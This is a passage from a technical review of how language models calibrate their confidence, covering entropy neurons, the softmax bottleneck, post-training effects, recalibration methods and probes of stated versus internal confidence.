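Liu and colleagues call the amount of this vector in h the prior loading factor, λ. The predicted probability of each token is roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power λ, times a factor that depends on the rest of h. In encyclopedia articles, λ fell as the model read more of the text. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and it jumped when they switched to another article midway. After about 250 tokens, λ averaged 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.44 in the 3B model and 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B, and was slightly negative in the 70B model.

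A prediction can still depend on token frequency when λ is zero. The rest of h is perpendicular to the frequency vector, but W can still turn it into logits that favour common tokens.

Changing λ can also change a model's answers. Cutting λ by 35% at every step raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on school mathematics from 87.7% to 89.4%. But Liu and colleagues chose this setting after seeing the results, and only two of the nine models they tested improved significantly at their best settings. They didn't test whether λ affects calibration.

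### GPT-2 without normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, removing it should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it by replacing the standard deviation in each normalisation step with a fixed average. They replaced the steps one at a time and trained the model further so that it could adapt. On web text, GPT-2 Medium's loss was only 0.025 nats higher than a control model's with normalisation and the same amount of extra training.

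In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the top three entropy neurons at their average activations lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, fixing the same neurons changed neither, even though they still had large weights pointing mostly into the effective null space. This strongly supports the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed.

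Baroni and colleagues also measured calibration in GPT-2 Medium. Removing normalisation lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 and raised the ECE from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The model became overconfident, as one would expect if its entropy neurons had stopped working.

Other results suggest that the neurons explain only part of this change. The extra training made them less effective even in the control model, so it may have contributed to the overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the control model's top three neurons brought its entropy close to that of the version without normalisation, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. In GPT-2 XL, removing normalisation raised the ECE only from 0.022 to 0.025. Baroni and colleagues report that disabling the top three neurons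 in that model had the opposite effect on confidence to that seen in the smaller models.

### Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

*Context Copying Modulation*, by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), reports entropy neurons in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and three smaller models. In each of the two larger models, they assigned 96 of the 4,096 directions to the effective null space. For GPT-2 Small they assigned 40 of 768, about three times as many as Stolfo and colleagues, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. The entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have relatively small weights, so a search for large weights would miss them.

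Tighidet and colleagues tested entropy neurons with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", give the answer it learned, or say something else. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average values changed the type of response in at most 1% of cases. The effect was larger on prompts where Llama 3 8B had originally said something else. On those prompts, 6.2% of responses switched to copying, compared with 0.2% when they fixed random neurons instead.

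Entropy neurons leave most predictions unchanged, but they do switch some. The models always chose their most likely token, and in Llama 3 8B a change of scale can't alter that choice, so the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions of each model and concluded that these neurons don't account for the difference in confidence between the versions. Post-training could still change how strongly the same neurons activate, and comparing which neurons count as entropy neurons wouldn't reveal that.

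### What one scale can and cannot fix

The softmax bottleneck doesn't restrict the overall scale of the logits. If W can produce a list of logits, it can also produce any multiple of that list from a longer or shorter h. Normalisation removes this freedom by fixing the length of h, and an unused direction restores it. Leaving 13 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions unused lowers the number of equally likely tokens that W can handle by less than 2%, since that number is roughly proportional to d by the estimates in the section on shared probability.

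One unused direction would be enough to adjust the scale, so it isn't clear why GPT-2 Small has about a dozen. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, encourages a larger null space. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest.

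Rescaling the logits can't solve the problem in the jester example. If the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", the two sums remain equal after all four logits are halved.

It also cannot correct the probabilities of the main candidates and the unlikely tokens separately. Suppose two tokens should be equally likely but have logits of 15 and 14, while 50,000 implausible tokens each have a logit of 0. The two main tokens then get 72% and 27%, and the rest share 1%. Dividing all the logits by 1.25 changes the two main probabilities to 57% and 26%, still far from even, and raises the implausible tokens' share to 17%. A greater weight on token frequency could reduce that share if the implausible tokens were rare, but not if they were common.

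The earlier layers must also detect when the model is likely to be wrong. Repetition is easy to see in the text, but a false belief may leave no such sign. Even when the scale is right, it corrects only token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy and token frequency neurons as a form of output-level calibration, and how a model forms confidence in its answer as a separate question.

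## Calibration measured before and after post-training

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest way to test whether a model's answer probabilities match its accuracy, because each answer is a single letter. Researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to 1, and treat the largest as the model's confidence.

Base models tend to do well on this test, and post-trained models do worse. Nakkiran and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) as early evidence that the calibration of base models can improve with size, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people prefer, often harms it. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al.,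 2025) reprints the two charts as an example of a well-calibrated base model that became less calibrated.

More recent open models have the same problem. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B. The models were overconfident, and Qwen2.5-14B's confidence on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was mostly close to 100%.

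Rank can't explain errors in the probabilities of four answer letters. Four probabilities that add up to 1 depend on only three differences between logits. A model with hidden dimension d = 3 can produce any three differences, provided the letters' output embeddings don't all lie in one plane and the hidden vector h can have a large enough norm. Multiple-choice tests therefore measure how well the earlier layers set h, but they can't detect a shortage of dimensions.

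### Why training on text favours calibration

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right on only 60% of those it answers with 70% confidence. Replacing every 70% with 60% would lower its average loss on these questions by 0.023 nats. As explained in the section on the rank theorem, a model is calibrated if no such replacement can lower its loss.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model's calibration error is small if and only if simple adjustments to its predictions would barely lower its loss. This holds even when the loss is far from the lowest possible. Their main result covers questions with two outcomes and allows only gradual adjustments, which a network could make with a few extra layers. If the best such adjustment would lower the cross-entropy by g nats, a smoothed version of the calibration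 error is at most √(g/2). For example, if g is at most 0.0002, this error is at most 0.01.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to whole responses. Take the set of responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let q be the model's total probability for the set and p its actual share of the training distribution. Multiplying the probability of every response in the set by s, and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, changes the loss by

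ln(1 + (s − 1)q) − p ln s.

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is q − p, so unless q and p are equal, some small change in s lowers the loss. If the model gives the set 30% and its real share is 25%, the best s is about 0.78, which lowers the loss by 0.006 nats. Because the argument uses a single threshold, it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

These results imply calibration only if the network can express the adjustments and the optimiser finds them. Lowering the loss on the training text must also lower it on new text, which is more plausible for a model trained roughly once on a huge corpus than for one trained many times on a small dataset. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated.

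They also give an example where a model can't express the adjustment. Two equally common classes have a single feature, which is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class 0 and from −1 to 3 in class 1. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best fit predicts 80% at a point where the true probability is 50%, and 90% at a point where it is 100%. Logistic regression could instead predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

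A narrow output layer can block an adjustment in the same way. On T-junctions alone, the model with one hidden number can't replace (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with the correct (1/2, 0, 1/2), so more training would not make it calibrated. The usual explanation for calibration applies only to adjustments that the output layer permits, such as a change in the scale of the logits or in the probabilities of four letters, so it doesn't rule out harm from the bottleneck.

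### From tokens to meanings

Open-ended answers are harder to calibrate because no single output represents the model's confidence in "Paris". To lower the total probability of all replies that mean Paris, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, including those of openings such as "It's" and "The". The right adjustment for each token depends on how likely that token is to lead to a reply that means Paris.

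Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer, even if it can't identify the correct one. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in its top answer would lower its loss. They also prove that a network that can already predict its own answers needs only a small addition to make such adjustments. They assume, but don't prove, that training finds adjustments that are easy to learn.

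More than 650 experiments tested the prediction on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with 50 responses sampled per question. The model's confidence was the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and error was measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

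Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Their calibration error had no visible correlation with their accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Larger models usually have wider hidden vectors, so if width limited calibration over meanings, the small models should have done worse. The experiments didn't vary width independently, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of width on answer probabilities.

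The models were poorly calibrated on the mathematics questions when they reasoned step by step before answering. Base models became underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 responses reach the right answer and the others give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, though its most common answer may be right on almost every question. This fits the theory, since a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its answer in advance.

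Nakkiran and colleagues tested this link directly on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to give the model's own GSM8K answers without any reasoning. Where the add-on matched those answers closely, the model was well calibrated. The cases with a poor match and a high calibration error were mainly those with step-by-step reasoning, along with some from the smallest model.

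The theory covers only a model's confidence in its most common answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over answers would require a much larger family of adjustments, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can't learn all of them from a realistic amount of data.

### Post-training with the same d and V

Post-training changes a model's weights but normally leaves the hidden width and the vocabulary almost unchanged. So if calibration gets much worse during post-training, the width of the output layer can't by itself be the cause.

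Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with two post-trained versions. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example responses. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions did better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO on Qwen3-4B, using identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, and the other two methods made calibration worse.

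The training objectives help explain the difference. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of questions that look the same to the model. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. If reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that says "yes" with probability q gets an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the reward favours certainty even though the evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues also attribute poor calibration after reinforcement learning to binary rewards.

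DPO has a similar effect when its strength parameter, β, is small. It compares the model's odds of giving one response rather than another with the same odds before training. If "yes" is preferred in 60% of pairs and "no" in the rest, the standard DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of "yes" by 1.5^(1/β). *Know When You're Wrong* uses β = 0.05, which makes the factor 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A model that started at the correct 60% would end above 99.9%. Real training runs may stop well before this point, but the objective pushes the model towards overconfidence.

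Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always preserve calibration, however. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction-tuned versions of several open models were visibly more overconfident on MMLU than the base versions, whichever instruction data the developers had used. Calibration also worsened when they fine-tuned models on the Tulu3 instruction data. Cross-entropy favours calibration only on text like the training text, so one likely reason for the different results is that instruction data doesn't resemble MMLU, whereas *Know When You're Wrong* drew its training labels from the same kinds of task that it tested.

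In the same paper, Huang and colleagues reduced overconfidence with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. It worked well for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, less well for the 3-billion version and least well for the 1-billion one. They argue that a small hidden width relative to the vocabulary sets a lower limit on the entropy of a model's predictions, so a narrow model can't become very overconfident and has less to gain from smoothing.

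If this is right, a narrow output layer protects against overconfidence, whereas explaining the effect of post-training would require it to cause overconfidence. Rank alone also cannot create such a floor. In the circle construction described earlier, two dimensions are enough to make any token almost certain if h is long enough, so a floor must come from limits on the lengths of the vectors. The three Llama models also differ in much more than width.

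### Are the new distributions harder to express?

Post-training leaves d and V the same, but the bottleneck might still make calibration worse if the distributions the model is trained to produce were harder for the output layer to express than those of ordinary text.

For multiple-choice questions, the argument about four letters rules this out. In other tasks, post-training usually makes outputs less varied. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that diversity falls at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation. Distributions with fewer plausible tokens generally require fewer dimensions, so post-training should, on average, make the output layer's task easier.

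Luo and colleagues also looked at where in the model the change arises. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, multiplying the vectors from intermediate layers by the output matrix to see which answer letter scored highest at each layer. When both versions chose the same letter, their intermediate layers gave similar probabilities, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they chose different letters, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

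Other studies improved calibration without widening the output layer. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested seven post-trained models, including Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found directions in the hidden vectors that separate ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites, then fine-tuned the models while penalising changes outside these directions. Calibration improved considerably, mainly because the models became less overconfident, and accuracy hardly changed. In preliminary tests, the models' answer probabilities were consistently better calibrated than their stated confidence.

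In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a small network to predict the error in each answer's probability from the model's hidden vectors. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.4, the network's target for that option is +0.6, and if it gives a wrong option 0.3, the target is −0.3. Adding the predicted corrections to the original probabilities halved the ECE of three 7-billion-parameter models on average. The average improvement was 49% on four benchmarks not used to train the network.

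In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, layers 17 to 21 gave the best corrections. As in Xu and colleagues' work on abstention, the hidden vectors contained information about correctness that the model's probabilities didn't fully reflect. The corrections concern only a handful of options, so they don't show that the output layer was too narrow to use this information. The method also raised accuracy, so the fall in ECE didn't come only from adjusting confidence in the same answers.

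### How much one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling tests whether overconfidence comes mainly from the scale of the logits. It fits a temperature T on questions with known answers, then applies T to new questions.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and the logit of its top letter exceeds each of the other three by 6 on 500 questions, by 3 on 300 and by 1 on 200. The best temperature for the accuracies below is about 2.

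| Lead in logits | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 87.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 35% | 47.5% | 35.5% |

The ECE falls from 0.166 to 0.012, while accuracy stays the same.

Real models can improve by almost as much. Luo and colleagues fitted a single temperature for each model on labelled answers, which reduced ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, a drop of about 86% in both cases.

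The paper's own method also fits one temperature, but it uses the base model instead of labelled answers. On questions where the base and post-trained models' computations stay close, it mainly matches the post-trained model's final probabilities to the base model's. Where the computations diverge, it gives more weight to matching how evenly each model's support for its chosen answer is spread over the later layers. The method reduced ECE to 2.9% for Llama, to 2.4% for Qwen, and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma-3-27B.

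These gains are strong evidence against missing rank as the main cause of overconfidence on such questions. The bottleneck doesn't restrict the overall scale of the logits, so the output layer could already produce the corrected distributions. Even with normalisation, reducing its learned scales and shifts would have the same effect as raising the temperature.

A single temperature isn't always enough to correct a model's calibration. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested several recalibration methods on a task of rating how much emotional arousal a text expresses, fitting each on 1,000 labelled examples. Platt scaling, which fits a shift as well as a scale, did much better than temperature scaling. The table gives ECEs for two measures of confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the answer and the probability that the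 model gives to its answer being true.

| Model and measure | Original | Temperature | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer tokens | 0.194 | 0.170 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer is true | 0.626 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, answer tokens | 0.334 | 0.211 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, answer is true | 0.819 | 0.391 | 0.007 |

Temperature scaling probably left a large error in the last row because the model assigns high probability to "true" and is usually wrong. The Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.103, which suggests that the model was right only about 12% of the time. A higher temperature pulls a yes-or-no probability towards 50% but never past it, so the error can't fall much below 0.38, close to the 0.391 in the table. Platt scaling also fits a shift, which can move the probability past 50%. Since two fitted numbers remove nearly all the measured error, missing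 rank is again an unlikely cause.

### Beyond the top answer

Multiple-choice tests use four tokens from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand or more. Open-ended answers can involve many more tokens, but grouping the answers by meaning hides how the model divides probability among different wordings. Neither kind of test would detect the errors that the softmax bottleneck is most likely to cause, such as a wrong split between two plausible words or too much probability on an implausible one.

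Comparing a model's entropy with its loss provides a rough check on the calibration of whole next-token distributions, as explained in the section on training. Cao and colleagues report that Braverman and co-workers (2020) made this comparison at each step of generated text. Entropy matched the loss in the early steps, then rose above it as the text grew longer. Calibrated next-token distributions would produce the early match, but so could overconfidence in some contexts cancelling underconfidence in others.

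The later mismatch probably comes from errors accumulating from step to step. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that even a model very close to the true distribution in cross-entropy can, in the worst case, have a large entropy mismatch over long texts. Excess entropy in long passages is therefore weak evidence about a single softmax step.

After post-training, a model's whole distribution can be far from correct even when it involves few tokens. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which Llama-2-13B-chat gave "5" more than 60% of the probability when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. An output layer of this size can easily represent an even split among ten numbers, since a width of 768 is enough for about 34 equally likely tokens by the estimate for random embeddings in the section on shared probability.

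Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct this. Suppose "5" has a 60% probability and the other nine numbers share the rest equally. At a temperature of 1.5, "5" would still have 39% of the probability assigned to the ten numbers. Much higher temperatures make the split more even, but they also raise the probability of tokens that aren't numbers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that for most of the models it tested, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and then collapsed.

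In the same study, the fine-tuned models came closer to the requested distributions than the original models did at any temperature, except in one case where the original model produced almost no valid outputs. The original models had therefore not learned to match these distributions as closely as output layers of the same width can.

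## Confidence stated in words and numbers

A model that writes "I am 73% sure" produces the number as it does any other text. It needs to put high probability on only one token or a few, so the width of the output layer is unlikely to be an obstacle. The constructions in the section on shared probability show that a two-dimensional hidden state is enough to make any single token the most probable.

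When models' stated probabilities are miscalibrated, they are usually too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then gave estimates for each conjecture that averaged 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%, for an ECE of 0.513. Estimating 10.3% for every conjecture would have lowered the Brier score from 0.35 to 0.09. The selection probably widened the gap, because picking conjectures with high estimates favours overestimates. A narrow output layer can't explain the gap, because "10%" is no harder to produce than "62%".

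### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues trace how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Their prompt contains the question and the model's short answer, then asks for one of several phrases, such as "almost certain". The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. To find out whether the model works out its confidence only on request, or forms it while answering and stores it, the researchers compared two positions in the text. These were the newline just after the answer, where the model hasn't yet read the request for a rating, and the final colon, where it produces the rating.

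Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues steered along directions that distinguish high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Steering at the newline moved the rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The effect of steering at the colon peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline had no effect.

They then replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, so the model no longer had access to its answer. High confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at only the newline in a single layer brought back part of the lost confidence.

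To test whether the newline carries confidence or only the content of the answer, the researchers copied its activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another highly rated question had much less effect, so the newline carries confidence.

Blocking attention between positions showed how the information travelled. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10%, no more than in a control test. With the original, longer prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens between them.

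These effects all peak in roughly the first 60% of the layers, far from the output matrix. Intervening just before the answer did not change the rating, even though the output matrix computes the probabilities of the answer's first token from the hidden vector at that position. Token probabilities and stated confidence therefore depend largely on different vectors.

Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the newline explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the answer's average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

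*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what else stated confidence might reflect. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two multiple-choice tests, confidence stated in words had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, while the probabilities of the answer letters reached 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. For the letter probabilities, this gap was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight model-test pairs.

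This result might only show that a model withholds answers when its confidence is low, in which case its confidence would predict that decision well whatever it measured. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Four reasoning models showed the same split between decision and correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along the direction for stated confidence also changed how readily the model withheld answers. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer. A model could consistently stand by the answers it rates highly and still be badly calibrated.

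### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, look for accuracy and stated confidence in the same model's hidden vectors. They use probes, small models trained to predict one quantity from another model's activations. They had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. The hidden vectors' positions along a single direction in layer 21 correlated with this share at 0.80. They trained another linear probe to predict stated confidence, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

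A small cosine between two directions is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. If two coordinates of the hidden vectors are always equal, reading along (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives the same number, even though the directions are perpendicular. Strongly anisotropic vectors make such cases possible. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This extends the result to more directions, but it is still a result about angles.

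The two probes also used different prompts, one requesting only a solution and the other only a rating. Within the rating prompt, the direction separating high from low confidence was partly aligned with the direction separating high from low accuracy (cosine up to 0.26). When one prompt requested both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt puts the rating first, and they took the hidden vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may be enough to cause the change.

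Their steering results are more relevant to the output layer. They prompted each model to adopt different levels of confidence, then subtracted the average hidden vector for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence. Adding or subtracting the resulting vector moved the model's stated confidence across most of the scale. The first three columns of numbers in the table give the average stated confidence on mathematics problems.

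| Model | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | ECE before | ECE after adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The output matrix was the same throughout, so it can produce both low and high confidence figures. A vector computed on base models also worked on their post-trained versions, lowering the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 88% to 11%.

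The last column comes from a method that sets the steering strength for each question. A probe first estimates the model's chance of success from the hidden vector at the end of the prompt, and a correction fitted on validation questions calibrates this estimate. The method then looks up the steering strength at which the model will, on average, state the calibrated estimate. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so steering doesn't affect its answers.

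Steering reduced ECE by a factor of 3 to 11. However, the steered model in effect outputs the probe's estimate, which Miao and Ungar had calibrated on labelled questions. They didn't calibrate the unsteered model's stated confidence this way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the hidden vectors.

### Do hidden vectors contain more than the stated figure?

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that predicts news events from retrieved articles. Their best-calibrated type of probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model's stated confidence was nearly right below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time.

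The probe was no better than stated confidence at telling good forecasts from bad ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758), so its advantage came from the scale of its probabilities. Replacing every stated 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44% would remove much of the error without any access to the hidden vectors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a similar correction, Platt scaling, reduced the ECEs of two probes from 0.141 and 0.125 to 0.072 and 0.039. Four measures based on the model's outputs had ECEs between 0.130 and 0.629 before scaling, but generally had lower ECEs than the probes afterward.

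In other cases, probes also rank answers better. Sarfati and colleagues found this for GLM-4.5-Air, which had not been trained on their forecasting questions, and for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe only on TriviaQA, and it beat stated confidence on both ECE and AUROC, on TriviaQA and on other factual datasets. The probe's ranking carried over to a mathematics test, but its probabilities did not.

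The contrast is greatest in small models that nearly always state the same figure. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B for a percentage after each trivia answer. It gave a figure at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time, but only 57% of its answers were right. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, instead compared hidden vectors with answer probabilities. They averaged the difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers over 50 questions and used the resulting direction to score new answers.

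| Model and task | AUROC from hidden vectors | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasting | 0.76 | 0.76 (stated confidence) |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.78 | 0.69 (stated confidence) |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.81 | 0.55 (stated confidence) |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.81 | 0.70 (token entropy) |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.75 (token probabilities) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science questions | 0.69 | 0.58 (answer probability) |

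Other studies use stronger baselines and get less favourable results. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe predicted a model's failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. The probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer did better, at 0.72 to 0.84, and the average failure rate of five other models on the same question did best, at 0.86 to 0.93. Other models' failures contain no information about this model's internal state, so the probe may mostly be measuring how hard the question is.

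*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from features of the prompt, including the category of the question. Adding the hidden vectors improved these predictions by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

The wording of an answer can also indicate whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that for freely generated answers, ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes. The paper also describes a task without such clues, in which the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid, and wrong claims look just like right ones. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, and the margin in the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were only 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden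 vectors can therefore contain more information than the output reveals, but here they did so only when the model could do part of the calculation.

Armstrong and colleagues' positive result has similar limits. Their science test used supplied right and wrong answers rather than the model's own. When they used the same direction to choose among a model's five answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, against 36.0% for taking the model's most likely answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. The direction also differs by task. In most models, the directions for science questions, biology and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular to each other, and the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on a test of completing everyday descriptions.

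The signal also appears to be spread out. Miao and colleagues, whose CORAL method corrects multiple-choice probabilities, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and removed individual features it had found. No single feature had more than a negligible effect, but a probe that combined many dimensions of the hidden vector worked well.

A model's hidden vectors can encode a mistake without indicating whether it will make the final answer wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted errors into earlier steps of arithmetic problems. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98. It was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, because the models sometimes recovered from the error. When asked for their confidence, the models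 gave mostly extreme values, and answers given with very high and very low confidence were wrong about equally often.

The results mostly agree once they are grouped by what each probe was compared with. Probes usually predict failures better than the confidence number a model writes, especially when that number hardly varies. Comparisons with token probabilities give mixed results, and probes add little to what the difficulty of the question or the wording of the answer already reveals. Stated confidence therefore leaves out useful information, but much of that information is available without a probe. The probability of "True" comes from the same output matrix as the stated number, so where that probability predicts failures well, the information has passed through the matrix.

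### Training models to state their confidence

As the previous section explained, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours certainty. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward that depends on the stated confidence p. A right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

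q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p².

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence p equals q, its real chance of being right. That maximum is q², so the model also scores higher by answering correctly more often.

On factual questions, training with this reward lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 35.8% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model learned to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, not just to lower its confidence overall.

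Before training, the model put most of the probability on high digits whether its answer was right or wrong. Training mainly changed the probabilities of the digits, left the hidden vectors much as they were, and didn't require a wider output layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a pattern the model already contained.

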